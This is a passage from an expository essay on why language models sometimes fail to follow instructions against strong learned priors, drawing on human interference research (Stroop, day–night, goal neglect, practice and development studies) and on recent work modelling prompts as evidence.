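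An intermediate slope can have more than one explanation. The average slope would be 0.1 if the instruction switched the habit off completely on 90% of items, regardless of prior strength, and left it untouched on the rest. It would also be 0.1 if the instruction reduced every habit to a tenth of its strength. Wang's measured slope of about 0.1 is far from the purely additive prediction, but it fits both explanations. Results for individual items could distinguish the two explanations, because an all-or-nothing switch would produce two distinct groups.

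If instructions only add evidence, any growth in P makes them harder to follow unless I grows enough to offset it. If instructions switch habits off, larger models can have far stronger priors without following instructions any less. A falling curve would then mean that the switch was failing more often or that I itself was shrinking.

### Prompts as evidence

We would expect the additive case if a model treated its prompt as Bayesian evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. On a log scale, this multiplication becomes addition, so P is the prior log-odds in favour of the habitual answer and I is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. If "fonder" is initially 900 times as probable as "heavy", the request for "heavy" needs a Bayes factor above 900 to make "heavy" the more probable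 answer.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with worked examples in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers typical of a persona it normally avoids, such as a narcissist, then asked whether it would say various statements. They also used steering, as Lou and colleagues did, to move the model towards or away from the persona. The effects of the examples and the steering added up in log-odds, although each further example had less effect than the one before. An equation with four fitted numbers predicted the model's average probabilities in conditions not used in the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98.

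This is good evidence that influences on a model can add in log-odds, but it doesn't establish a slope of 1 for instructions. Bigelow and colleagues used examples rather than a single contrary instruction. They also fitted one prior to each persona and did not test whether individual questions with stronger priors lost correspondingly more margin.

Other experiments suggest that the prior's weight varies. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models predicted numbers from a few examples, and the names of the input variables suggested how the quantities should be related. Five examples that contradicted the names moved the predictions about as far as 2.4 examples did without names. The prior accounted for 43% of the prediction overall, but this share ranged from 17% to 100% across tasks. The share was 100% in a task about soil strength, where the predictions followed the names even when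 all five examples contradicted them.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, build such a weight into their theory. They describe a model as a product of two "experts", one that predicts the next token from the whole context and one that follows the local pattern. They raise each expert's probabilities to a power, which acts as its weight, and the two weights add up to 1. If the local expert has a weight of 0.3, an extra unit of preference for the habitual answer reduces the margin by 0.3 units. So two influences can add in log-odds without the prior counting in full. Douglas and colleagues also point out that a model's size doesn't necessarily determine the balance between the experts, which could explain why scaling curves are irregular.

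They call a prior strong if removing the task description hardly changes the output probabilities. This requires I to be close to zero, but P, which measures prior strength here, could have any value. On Redefine, removing the description changed the smallest GPT-2 model's next-token distribution by only 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the model still averaged 62.5% for correct completions. This suggests that it often gave the right answer without using the instruction, unless the two answers held so little of the total probability that a shift between them barely changed the measure.

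The weight can also change within a single text. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied a simple prior, how common each token is in general. They write a model's prediction as this frequency raised to a power λ, multiplied by a term for the context. In log-odds, each unit of the frequency prior reduces the margin by λ, so the prior counts in full when λ is 1 and has no effect when λ is 0. In Llama models, λ fell as coherent text accumulated and stayed high when the tokens were shuffled. Where two unrelated articles were joined, λ jumped and then fell again.

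Larger models generally settled at a lower λ. If the same were true of the priors that compete with instructions, a larger model could follow instructions more often even with a larger P and no increase in I. But word frequency is a different kind of prior, and on its own it would favour the instructed answer in the quote item, because "heavy" is more common than "fonder".

### What the two-term model cannot explain

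A small I can mean either that the model misread the instruction or that it retrieved the relevant information and failed to use it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) separates these cases by testing whether models can retrieve a piece of context from a long document and whether they can interpret an expression whose meaning depends on it. At distances of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved the context perfectly but still did worse on the interpretation. In the two-term model, I would be low both for this failure and for a failure to find the context.

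The instruction term I can also be negative. In Rana's experiment, naming a forbidden word made it more likely. The two-term model allows this but doesn't explain it. On 62 prompts, the instruction failed even though the word's probability without it was below 0.2. The instruction raised that probability by an average of 0.41 on these prompts. A prior that weak cannot explain the failures, and an instruction with a fixed positive effect would have prevented most of them.

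One I and one P can't describe a long output, because the competition can recur at many points. If a model had an independent 99% chance of obeying at each of 100 points, it would obey at all 100 only 37% of the time. But the points aren't independent, because the text the model has already written becomes part of its prompt. Douglas and colleagues found that models asked to write the alphabet without a particular letter tended to include that letter once they had written enough of the usual sequence. They also report that GPT-4o, asked in 2024 for the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26.

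## What do human interference tasks measure?

Interference tasks measure how much a competing response slows people down or causes them to make mistakes. The score depends on how strong the competing response is and how well the instruction guides behaviour, and, like the margin in a language model, it can't separate the two. Psychologists disagree about whether different tasks measure the same ability to inhibit responses.

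### Four tasks

| Task | Competing response | Instruction | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Read the word | Name the colour of the ink | Extra time on conflicting words, compared with neutral items |
| Flanker | Respond to the neighbouring letters | Respond only to the target letter | Extra time when the neighbours call for the other response |
| Go/no-go | Press the button | Press for everything except one kind of stimulus | Presses on trials that call for none |
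| Day–night | Say "day" to a sun and "night" to a moon | Say "night" to the sun and "day" to the moon | Share of correct answers |

The competing responses have different origins. People have read words and called sunny scenes "day" for years before the experiment. In the go/no-go task, pressing becomes a habit during the session because most trials call for it. The flanker task may involve no old habit. In the original version, people pressed a lever one way for H or K and the other way for S or C. An S beside an H slowed them down because the same instructions assigned S to the opposite response, and the effect was larger when the letters were closer together.

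The Stroop and day–night tasks are therefore the best human parallels to a conflict between an instruction and a prior that a language model learned in training. The other two tasks are more like a conflict between different parts of a prompt.

The day–night task needs no reading, so it suits young children. But they must remember two rules, which could be difficult in itself. In *The relationship between cognition and action* (1994), Gerstadt, Hong and Diamond checked this by having children say "day" to one abstract design and "night" to another. This control serves as a neutral condition, with the same memory load but no habit to overcome. Even the youngest children, aged three and a half, did well on it.

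### Why words disturb colours more than colours disturb words

Conflicting words slow colour naming far more than conflicting colours slow reading. When Stroop had 70 students read 100 colour names aloud, printing the words in conflicting colours added only 2.3 seconds, or 5.6%, whereas conflicting words had added 47 seconds to colour naming. Stroop attributed the difference to training. People nearly always respond to a printed word by reading it, but they may name a colour, admire it, reach for it or avoid it.

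Another explanation is that reading is faster than colour naming, so the word reaches the point of decision first. If so, a colour with enough of a head start should slow reading. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) describes an experiment that showed the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word. The colour still didn't slow reading, so speed can't be the only cause.

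### A network with two pathways

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland proposed that the cause is the strength of each process, and built a small neural network to show how this could work. It has one pathway for colours and one for words. Each pathway has two input units, for red and green, which feed two intermediate units. Both pathways feed the same two output units, for the answers "red" and "green". Two more units represent the instructions to respond to the colour or to the word.

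They trained the network by backpropagation, which adjusts connections to reduce errors. Developers also use this method to train language models. Every pass through the training data included every word, but each colour appeared with a probability of 0.1, so the network got about ten times as much training in reading as in colour naming. No training example combined a word with a colour. The extra training gave the word pathway stronger connections. The connection from an input unit to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours.

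The intermediate units have a bias of about −4, which keeps them nearly inactive. An instruction unit adds 4 to the units in its own pathway and so cancels the bias. If x is the sum of a unit's inputs and bias, then:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

This curve is steep around x = 0 and almost flat when x is strongly negative, so a unit responds much more to a stimulus once the instruction has cancelled its bias. Without the instruction's support, a word unit has x = 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives an activation of 0.20. The table shows the formula's results for both pathways under both instructions, leaving out random noise.

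| Instruction | Pathway | Activation before the stimulus | Activation after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | Colour | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Name the colour | Word | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Read the word | Word | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Read the word | Colour | 0.02 | 0.14 |

When the instruction is to name the colour, the word pathway still becomes partly active, and its strong connections to the output units push towards the wrong answer. When the instruction is to read the word, the colour pathway is less active and its output connections are weaker, so it has little effect.

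The output units feed noisy counters, and the network answers when one counter reaches a threshold. The number of steps this takes represents reaction time. A conflicting word delays the correct answer but isn't active enough to determine the response. The simulation reproduced the asymmetry between words and colours, and the finding that a conflicting word slows people more than a matching word speeds them up. This happens mainly because the activation curve flattens near its maximum, so supporting input raises the correct answer's activation less than conflicting input lowers it.

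Interference depends on how strong a process is relative to its competitor. Colour naming is weaker than reading, but stronger than naming shapes by names people have only just learned.

The instruction in this network changes how responsive each pathway is, rather than giving evidence for "red" or "green". The habit loses much of its influence but is not switched off. This is close to the intermediate case in the two-term model, where the instruction reduces the weight of the prior.

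The network also produces interference without a special mechanism for suppressing reading, although Cohen and colleagues suspected that attention suppresses the irrelevant pathway as well as supporting the relevant one. A textbook account, LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, likewise describes control as excitatory support for the weaker pathway. Someone who does well on the Stroop task may therefore be good at keeping the instruction to name the colour in mind without being especially good at inhibition.

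The network's fit to human data is less impressive than it looks because Cohen and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attentional effect separately for different experiments, so the model doesn't provide an independent measure of control. They also supplied the instruction already interpreted, as an active unit, so the model excludes errors in interpreting it. When two processes are about equally strong, each interferes with the other more in people than in the network.

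### Competing answers and competing tasks

When people are asked to name ink colours, the word "RED" in blue ink creates two conflicts. It suggests a wrong answer, and it prompts people to read the word instead of naming the colour. Levin and Tzelgov (2016), in *What Klein’s “Semantic Gradient” Does and Does Not Really Show*, call the first informational conflict and the second task conflict. The word "DOG" in red ink produces only task conflict, because "dog" is not the name of a colour.

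To estimate the two separately, Levin and Tzelgov had speakers of Hebrew and Russian name the colours of shapes, letter strings, neutral words, words associated with colours, and colour words. Readable material reliably slowed people down compared with shapes, and colour words had a strong further effect. Whether the letters formed a real word made only a small and unstable difference, and so did whether a word was associated with a colour, as "tomato" is with red.

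A congruent item such as "BLUE" in blue ink still involves task conflict, although reading the word and naming its colour give the same answer. Levin and Tzelgov cite brain imaging in which the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with monitoring conflict, responded more to congruent words than to rows of crosses. People normally name the colour of congruent words quickly. But in experiments that weakened control, they responded more slowly to these words than to neutral items, as one would expect if the urge to read were interfering with colour naming.

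The choice of baseline therefore affects what an interference score includes. Comparing incongruent with congruent trials mainly captures conflict between answers, because people tend to read the word in both. Comparing incongruent trials with coloured patches also captures the conflict between reading the word and naming the colour. For a language model, an unfamiliar opening such as "The gardener's boots were" removes both the familiar last word and the cue to recite a saying. The congruent version, in which the requested word is "fonder", removes only the conflict between answers. On the Prize's Prompt Injection task, by contrast, the main conflict is between two tasks, copying a sentence and obeying the command inside it.

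Interference also depends on whether the distracting word is a possible answer. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named pictures of five animals while ignoring a printed word. They took 657 milliseconds in the control condition, 748 when the word named an animal outside the set and 781 when it named another animal in the set. So 91 of the 124 milliseconds of interference remained when the word could never be a correct answer. Those words still named animals, so we can't attribute all 91 milliseconds to task conflict.

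Diamond, Kirkham and Amso (2002), in *Conditions Under Which Young Children Can Hold Two Rules in Mind*, changed the answers in the day–night task. Children aged four to four and a half gave 65% correct answers in the standard version, but 94% when they had to say "dog" to one picture and "pig" to the other, even though they still had to avoid saying "day" or "night". Diamond and colleagues suggest that the standard task is hard because thinking of "night" also brings "day" to mind. A test for language models could also vary how closely the instructed answer is related to the habitual one while keeping the prior strength the same.

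### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

People sometimes fail to follow an instruction they have understood, even when no strong habit opposes it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*.

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured rule neglect in 88 adults. Each person did two computer tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with shapes, and each task had five rules for which key to press. No one could start until they had correctly explained what to do under every rule. The experimenters counted a rule as neglected if the person got fewer than 25% of its trials right. People neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule correctly after the task.

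People had about two seconds for each display, so some of these failures may have happened because a rule took too long to apply, rather than through neglect in the strict sense. The rate ranged from 19% for the last rule in the instructions to 42% for the second.

How well people followed the rules correlated at 0.57 with their scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. The correlation was the same after the experimenters excluded every rule that a person couldn't state at the end, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Duncan and colleagues propose that people have to turn instructions into a mental programme that controls what they do at each step, and that part of an instruction can drop out of this programme even though the person still remembers it.

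In earlier experiments by the same group, people also neglected a rule more often when the instructions described more rules, even if they knew they wouldn't need the others in that block. Later results narrowed this finding by showing that when people can divide a task into separate parts, neglect depends on the complexity of each part and not on the total.

The rules in these tasks were new and arbitrary, so the failures are hard to blame on a strong prior. In the two-term model, the instruction term I would be small even though the person could repeat the instruction perfectly. Stroop errors can have the same cause. People with lower working memory capacity usually make more Stroop errors than others, but reminding people of the goal during the task removes this difference, even though the reminders don't change how well they read.

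### Is inhibition a single ability?

If a single ability to inhibit responses determined performance on all these tasks, people with little Stroop interference should also have little flanker interference and make few go/no-go errors. Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) tested this in *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?*, using eleven tasks with younger and older adults. Scores on different tasks correlated only weakly. The best-fitting statistical model had two abilities, one for withholding habitual responses and one for ignoring distractions, but it explained little of the variation. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether inhibition is a measurable trait.

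Weak correlations can also come from unreliable scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from measurement error. Interference scores have a particular problem because they subtract one reaction time from another. If both conditions have reliability r and equally large differences between people, and people's times in the two conditions correlate at c, then:

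reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose r is 0.9 and c is 0.8. Each reaction time is then very reliable, but their difference has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The subtraction removes the general speed that both conditions share but keeps the error from each.

Low reliability in turn makes real relationships between tasks look weaker. The correlation we expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 and each score has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. Duncan and colleagues corrected their own result for this effect. Their rule score had a reliability of 0.79 and the intelligence test 0.87, so the correction raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.69.

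Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The Reliability Paradox*, measured how consistent people's scores were when they repeated seven common tasks, including the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. The reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were low for such widely used tasks. Hedge and colleagues argue that these tasks became popular because their effects are easy to replicate, which happens when nearly everyone shows a similar amount of the effect. That similarity also makes it hard to measure differences between people reliably. The Stroop effect can therefore be one of the firmest findings in psychology even though a Stroop score is a poor way to compare two people.

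Unreliability can't be the whole explanation, because Rey-Mermet and colleagues found weak correlations even though their individual task scores were reasonably reliable. A reliable score may also measure something other than control. Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016), in *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people as they looked at colours and words separately, with no conflict to resolve. The timing of a brain response to words relative to colours accounted for at least 40% of the variation in their later Stroop interference. The sample was small and the correlation was strongest at one electrode out of 32, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that some people show more interference because of how they process words and colours, whatever their level of control.

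People whose response to words came later, relative to colours, showed more interference. This is surprising because we would expect the opposite if fast reading caused the interference.

Researchers who defend a general ability usually describe it as something broader than inhibition. In *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, Miyake and Friedman (2012) argue that tests of self-control, memory updating and task switching share a common factor. After accounting for this factor, they find nothing specific to inhibition. They interpret the factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide other processing, which is what the instruction units do in the network of Cohen and colleagues. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) make a related case that many complex tasks require attention control, and they report promising results from new tests of it. Better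 tests can help because they can produce a score without subtraction, for example by shortening the time limit until a person reaches a set level of accuracy.

These replies do more to address the measurement problem than to defend the original concept. They support the idea that people have a general ability to maintain goals, but give little reason to think people have a separate, all-purpose ability to suppress habits.

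### What carries over to language models

The experimental design of these tasks is the easiest part to apply to models, because the change in a model's margin from neutral to incongruent items can replace the change in reaction time.

However, no measure of a model's direct answer corresponds exactly to reaction time. In people, conflict mostly delays the correct answer. In the experiment by Naber and colleagues, participants were 15 milliseconds slower on incongruent trials than on neutral ones, and their accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. A language model computes each token with the same number of layers, whether the choice is easy or hard, so it can't wait for more evidence before producing a one-word answer. A conflict that only delays a person might therefore make a model give the wrong answer, in which case the model's higher error rate wouldn't show that its control was weaker.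 Reasoning models can write more before they answer, but the length of that text also depends on their training and the prompt.

The idea of two competing pathways can be applied to language models as a hypothesis. It predicts that the same skill can be the habit in one test and the instructed task in another, depending on the strength of the skill it competes with. The network's separate instruction unit has no obvious equivalent in a language model, which has to work out the instruction from the same text that triggers the habit. It is therefore harder to tell in a language model than in the network whether an error comes from poor understanding of the instruction or weak control over the habit.

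Research on goal neglect offers a way to tell whether a model that fails to follow an instruction can still state it. An experimenter can ask the model to state the instruction and compare the answer with what the model does. It is best to ask after the task or in a separate conversation, because asking first would act as a reminder.

Findings about differences between people don't necessarily apply to models, so the weak correlations among people's scores on different interference tasks don't tell us whether a model that resists one kind of prior will resist another. To find out, we would have to test many models on several tasks. Until then, a good score on a Stroop-like test is evidence only of how well a model does on that test, not of its inhibitory control in general.

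Interference measurements in models also have a reliability problem. Experimenters who can read a model's probabilities avoid the random variation in human reaction times, but their results still depend on the items and wording they choose, as happened with the Qwen3.5 models. If two models differ by only a few points in interference, new wordings could reverse their order.

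## How do growing up and practice change interference?

Printed words don't interfere with colour naming in children who can't yet read. Interference appears within months of the first reading lessons, usually peaks after two or three years of reading, and then declines towards adulthood. Practice reduces interference in adults too, and enough practice at a new skill can make it interfere with an older one. But people who train themselves to withhold responses mostly improve on tasks like the ones they practised.

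### The rise and fall of word interference

Several studies have found that Stroop interference rises during childhood before it falls. The first study to cover the whole lifespan, by Comalli, Wapner and Werner (1962), tested people aged 7 to 80. *How does Stroop interference change with practice?* (2023) reports that interference in that study was greatest in the youngest children, fell until the ages of 17 to 19 and then stayed level until 44. But the youngest children had already started to read. A year later, Rand and colleagues used the same method with children as young as six and found that interference rose until the age of nine before it fell. An Italian study of children aged 3 to 10 put the peak at seven. Schiller (1966) found slight interference in first grade, the most in second and third grade, and less from fifth grade on.

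A study that starts at age seven can therefore miss the rise in interference, just as a series of models that starts at a large size can miss the first half of a U-shaped curve.

Slow responses can also distort the curve. Suppose a conflicting word slows a child from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds and an adult from 500 to 600. The child shows twice as much interference in milliseconds, but both are 20% slower. Among the early studies of children, only Schiller's corrected for this. *Stroop Interference is a Composite Phenomenon* does so by converting each child's times into z-scores:

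z = (average time in one condition − the child's overall average) ÷ the child's overall standard deviation

Interference here is the difference between the z-scores for conflicting words and for rows of x's. In one experiment, 137 French schoolchildren named the colours aloud. Interference was smaller at ages 6–7 than at 8–9 or 10–11, and the two older groups did not differ. In another, 218 children responded by pressing buttons, and interference did not change significantly with age. With both experiments combined, interference was 0.20 standard deviations in the youngest group and 0.40 and 0.39 in the older two. The evidence in these data that interference rises with age therefore comes mainly from the spoken task, and the oldest children were too young to show when it begins to decline.

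The spoken experiment also separated task conflict from conflict between answers by comparing rows of x's, neutral words such as "dog", colour-related words such as "sky" and colour words such as "blue". The youngest children were slower with any real word than with x's, but colour-related words and colour words did not slow them significantly more than neutral words. In the older groups, each step from x's to colour words added interference. The urge to read thus seems to interfere at a younger age than the meanings of the words do, so treating the habit as a single thing that gets stronger is too simple.

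### A growing habit and maturing control

The usual explanation for a peak in interference is that reading and control develop at different rates. *I Can Read These Colors* (Arsalidou, Agostino and colleagues, 2013) gives typical figures for both. Children correctly read about 50 words a minute when they start, and gain about 13 words a minute each year until they are 10 or 11. Control takes longer to mature. Children aged 6 to 8 need about 50 milliseconds more than those aged 9 to 12 to stop a response they are about to make, and the older children still need about 30 milliseconds more than teenagers.

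A simple formula with invented numbers shows how these two schedules can produce a peak. Let h be the strength of the reading habit and w the share of it that control fails to hold back:

interference = h × w

| Age | Habit, h | Share not held back, w | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Adult | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Control improves at every step in the table, but interference more than doubles between ages six and eight. Measuring control by interference would therefore wrongly rank the eight-year-old below the six-year-old.

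*The temporal dynamics of the Stroop effect* (Ménétré and Laganaro, 2023) cites evidence for this account. Interference follows a curve through the school years, but the curve becomes a straight line when researchers take each child's reading level into account. We would expect this if learning to read caused the bend.

Psychologists disagree about which ability matures as interference declines during childhood. Many say it is inhibition, but Comalli and colleagues attributed the decline to a growing ability to keep to a course of action despite intrusions, which is closer to maintaining a goal than to suppressing a habit. The pattern of decline fits either explanation.

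The shape of the curve also depends on whether researchers measure time or errors. Arsalidou and colleagues tested 151 people, who pressed a key for the colour of each item. The table compares conflicting colour words with rows of x's.

| Group | Age | Extra time (ms) | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 | 7–8 | 57 | 17 |
| Grade 4 | 9–10 | – | 9 |
| Grade 6 | 11–12 | 82 | 6 |
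| Grade 8 | 13–14 | 87 | 11 |
| Grade 10 | 15–16 | 66 | 3 |
| Adults | 20–29 | 45 | 0 |

The table omits the time for grade 4 because the published difference, 59 milliseconds, does not match the group's published averages, which differ by 27 milliseconds.

Interference measured by response time is greatest at ages 13–14, years later than in Schiller's experiment, but interference measured by errors is greatest in the youngest group and mostly falls with age. The differences in time between age groups are also small compared with the variation between people, since the standard deviation within the grade 2 group was 116 milliseconds. The time limit may explain part of the mismatch between the two measures. Each item stayed on the screen for only 1.35 seconds, and a missing response counted as an error. Some of the youngest children's slowest responses were therefore probably counted as errors,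 which would reduce the interference measured in their response times.

The errors are more useful than the response times for comparisons with a language model's direct answers, because a model can't take longer over a hard word. The errors show no early rise, but this experiment included no six-year-olds, so it could have missed one.

### Children who read poorly

The evidence is mixed on whether poor readers show less interference than good readers, as they should if interference depended only on the strength of the reading habit. Naber and colleagues cite one study in which poor readers named colours faster than they read words and showed little interference, while good readers showed the opposite pattern. They also cite studies in which children with poor reading skills showed as much interference as other children, or more.

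Naber and colleagues suggest that poor readers may have to pay more attention to a word to understand it, which makes the word more distracting. Some of these children may also have weaker control. In the formula, h would be lower and w higher, so their product could be higher or lower. Comparing good and poor readers can't separate these explanations, because the children may differ in much more than reading. The French experiments don't help separate them either, because they excluded children whose reading was 18 months or more behind the expected level.

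### Tasks that need no reading

Learning to read has little effect on tasks based on a habit that children acquire before they start school. If control is what matures after they acquire the habit, interference on these tasks should decline from the youngest age tested. *The developmental pattern of stimulus and response interference* (Jongen and Jonkman, 2008) reviews several such tasks.

| Task | Ages tested | Change with age |
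|---|---|---|
| Say "day" to a moon and "night" to a sun | 3½–7 | Greatest at 3½–4½, then falls |
| Name an animal's body when the head may belong to another animal | 3–16 | Greatest at 3–6, then falls until it is no longer significant at 13–16 |
| Name a picture while hearing a conflicting word | 3–12 and adults | Present up to age 7, absent at 8–11 |
| Name the colour of an object shown in an unusual colour | 3½–6½ | About the same at every age |

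Most of these results support the idea that control matures, but the timing differs between tasks. Interference from heard words disappears by about age eight, while interference in the animal task lasts several years longer, with the largest drop between ages 5–6 and 7–8. Performance on the last task in the table does not improve over three years in which performance on the day–night task improves a great deal. One reason may be that children keep getting better at recognising and naming objects, so the habit strengthens along with control.

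Jongen and Jonkman also tested 54 children aged 6 to 12 and 21 adults on a two-button version of the unusual-colour task. Every age group slowed by a similar amount when an object's usual colour called for the other button. But the children made more errors than the adults, even at ages 10 to 12. A researcher who looked only at response times would have concluded that control was already mature at six.

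### Knowing a new rule and sorting by the old one

Young children can also state a rule correctly but fail to follow it. Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) studied this with a card-sorting game in *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them*. A child might first sort pictures of red rabbits and blue boats by colour, and then be told to sort them by shape. Three-year-olds typically keep sorting by colour, even though they point to the right places when the experimenter asks where the rabbits and boats go in the shape game. Most five-year-olds switch without trouble.

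Children in this game learned the old rule only minutes earlier, yet three-year-olds may stick to it even after using it to sort a single card. The conflict is therefore between two instructions rather than an instruction and years of experience. The closest equivalent in a language model is a prompt that changes the rules halfway through.

In *All Together Now*, Munakata and Yerys (2001) challenged the usual interpretation by pointing out that the questions are easier than the sorting. A red rabbit belongs in one tray by colour and the other by shape, whereas "Where do the rabbits go?" mentions only the shape. When they asked three-year-olds where the *red rabbits* go in the shape game, the children answered about as badly as they sorted. On this view, the children know the new rule well enough to answer when nothing competes with it, but too weakly to answer correctly when the old rule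 competes.

The same objection applies to asking a language model to repeat its instructions. It is easier for a model to report that the quote must end in "heavy" than to say which word should follow "Absence makes the heart grow" in this task, because the second question itself cues the familiar ending. If a model passed the first test and failed the second, we couldn't conclude that it fully understood the instruction and merely lacked control.

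### Eight days of naming ink colours

Many things change as people age, but an experimenter can vary practice alone. In 1935, Stroop had 32 students name the ink colours of 200 conflicting words a day for eight days. Their average time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds.

Part of this gain came from faster colour naming in general. The time for 50 plain coloured symbols fell from 28.7 seconds before the practice to 24.7 seconds after it. Subtracting these times gives the interference:

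before: (49.6 − 28.7) ÷ 50 = 0.418 seconds per word

after: (32.8 − 24.7) ÷ 50 = 0.162 seconds per word

By this calculation, interference fell by 61%. MacLeod (1998), in *Training on integrated versus separated Stroop tasks*, reports an 80% drop, to about 0.082 seconds, but calls it probably a considerable overestimate. The 0.082 seconds comes from subtracting the time the students took on plain colours before they practised. Either way, a good deal of interference remained after 1,600 words.

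Practice in naming colours also slowed the students' reading. Before it, they read 50 colour names printed in conflicting colours in 19.4 seconds. Afterwards, they took 34.8 seconds, so the colours now interfered with reading, which they had hardly done before. When the students repeated the test the next day, they took only 22.0 seconds, and more than four-fifths of the slowdown had gone. Stroop concluded that reviving an old association is easier than strengthening a new one against it. The quick recovery also suggests that some of the students were still in the routine of naming colours on the first test after practice, and that the practice had done little to their ability to read.

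Later experiments gave conflicting results on this reverse effect. MacLeod describes one by Dulaney and Rogers (1994) in which a single practice session cut interference with colour naming from 340 to 180 milliseconds per item, while interference with reading grew from 16 to 74. In MacLeod's own experiments, students practised for 5 days with 108 trials a day, or for 10 days with 288 a day. Interference with colour naming fell sharply over the first three days and slowly after that, but the training did not affect word reading.

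The amount of practice can't explain the difference, since ten days of 288 trials each is more than Stroop's students had. The format might explain it, because Stroop presented many items together, as did Dulaney and Rogers, whereas MacLeod presented them one at a time. MacLeod's first experiment also mixed conflicting words with matching and neutral items, so only a third of the trials required people to overcome the word.

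Practice can thus greatly reduce interference while leaving the habit of reading almost intact. People seem to get better at using the colour when a word is present, without becoming worse readers.

### Shapes with the names of colours

Reading is so well practised that no laboratory training can match it. In *Training and Stroop-like Interference*, MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) therefore created a new habit. They taught people a different colour name for each of four unfamiliar shapes. People practised on white shapes for 20 days. At intervals, they also saw the shapes in conflicting colours, such as the shape called "red" printed in yellow, and had to name either the shape or the colour.

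| Days of practice | Times people had named each shape | Do colours disturb shape naming? | Do shapes disturb colour naming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 504 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 2,520 | Little or not at all | Yes |

After one day of practice, naming a shape took over 100 milliseconds longer than naming a colour. After 20 days, naming a shape was slightly faster, and the direction of interference had reversed.

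During training, people practised only the shapes. Colour naming went from undisturbed to easily disturbed because naming the shapes had become a stronger skill. Whether a skill looks automatic therefore depends on what it competes with. The same was true in the two-pathway network, which reproduced this reversal. The experiment is also better evidence that practice itself causes interference than any comparison of good and poor readers, because the same people changed as they practised.

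Habits acquired through practice can last. Grégoire and Poulin-Charronnat (2019), in *Does a non-practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time?*, report that extensive training in naming shapes still interfered with colour naming three months later. The interference that Stroop's students developed in reading mostly disappeared within a day, but their new habit had to compete with a lifetime of reading.

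Interference may depend on more than relative practice. *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2023) describes a musical version of the task, in which people name notes while ignoring the note names written with them, or do the reverse. Both skills improved with practice, but the two kinds of interference did not change in parallel. The explanation that best fitted the results included both the strength of the disturbing skill and how well the disturbed skill resists interference. A skill might gain this resistance with practice, so a single number for the gap between two skills could leave out part of what training changes.

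### Training inhibition in general

People in these experiments practised a particular task. Other researchers have tried to improve inhibition itself, hoping the benefits would extend to tasks people had not practised.

In *Training and Transfer Effects of Executive Functions in Preschool Children*, Thorell, Lindqvist and colleagues (2009) studied 65 children aged four and five. One group played computer games that trained inhibition for 15 minutes a day over five weeks, and another played games that trained working memory. A third group played ordinary computer games, and a fourth only took the tests. The inhibition group improved on two of the three kinds of task it practised, but did no better than the control groups on other tests of inhibition, working memory or attention. The working-memory group improved on memory tests it had not practised. But with about 16 children in each group,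 the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of the inhibition training.

In a much larger trial, Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 235 children aged 6 to 13 to eight weeks of training in either response inhibition or response speed (*Cognitive Control Training with Domain-General Response Inhibition Does Not Change Children's Brains or Behavior*). The inhibition group improved on closely related measures of control and still had an advantage a year later. But the training had no effect on decision-making, school achievement, mental health, reasoning or creativity, and brain scans showed no change in structure or function. The statistical analysis gave strong evidence that these wider effects were absent, rather than just failing to detect them.

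The two trials differ on whether training helps with similar tasks, and the larger one is the better guide. Neither gives much evidence that people can strengthen a general ability to override habits. This is consistent with the weak correlations between different interference tasks.

### What this suggests about language models

The childhood curve suggests that interference in a single model might rise while the model learns common wordings and fall later, if the ability to give instructions priority develops more slowly. Researchers could look for this pattern in checkpoints saved during training. The later fall isn't guaranteed, though. Children's control improves partly because their brains mature, and a model that only learned to predict text might keep strengthening its habits without improving its control to match.

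The shape-naming experiment supports the prediction that the direction of interference depends on how much training each response has had. If developers trained a model on an unusual response for long enough, that response could become the habit, and the model might then have trouble giving the ordinary one. The ink-colour experiments suggest that such training could also help the model follow instructions better without removing the old prior, which could return after a little further training.

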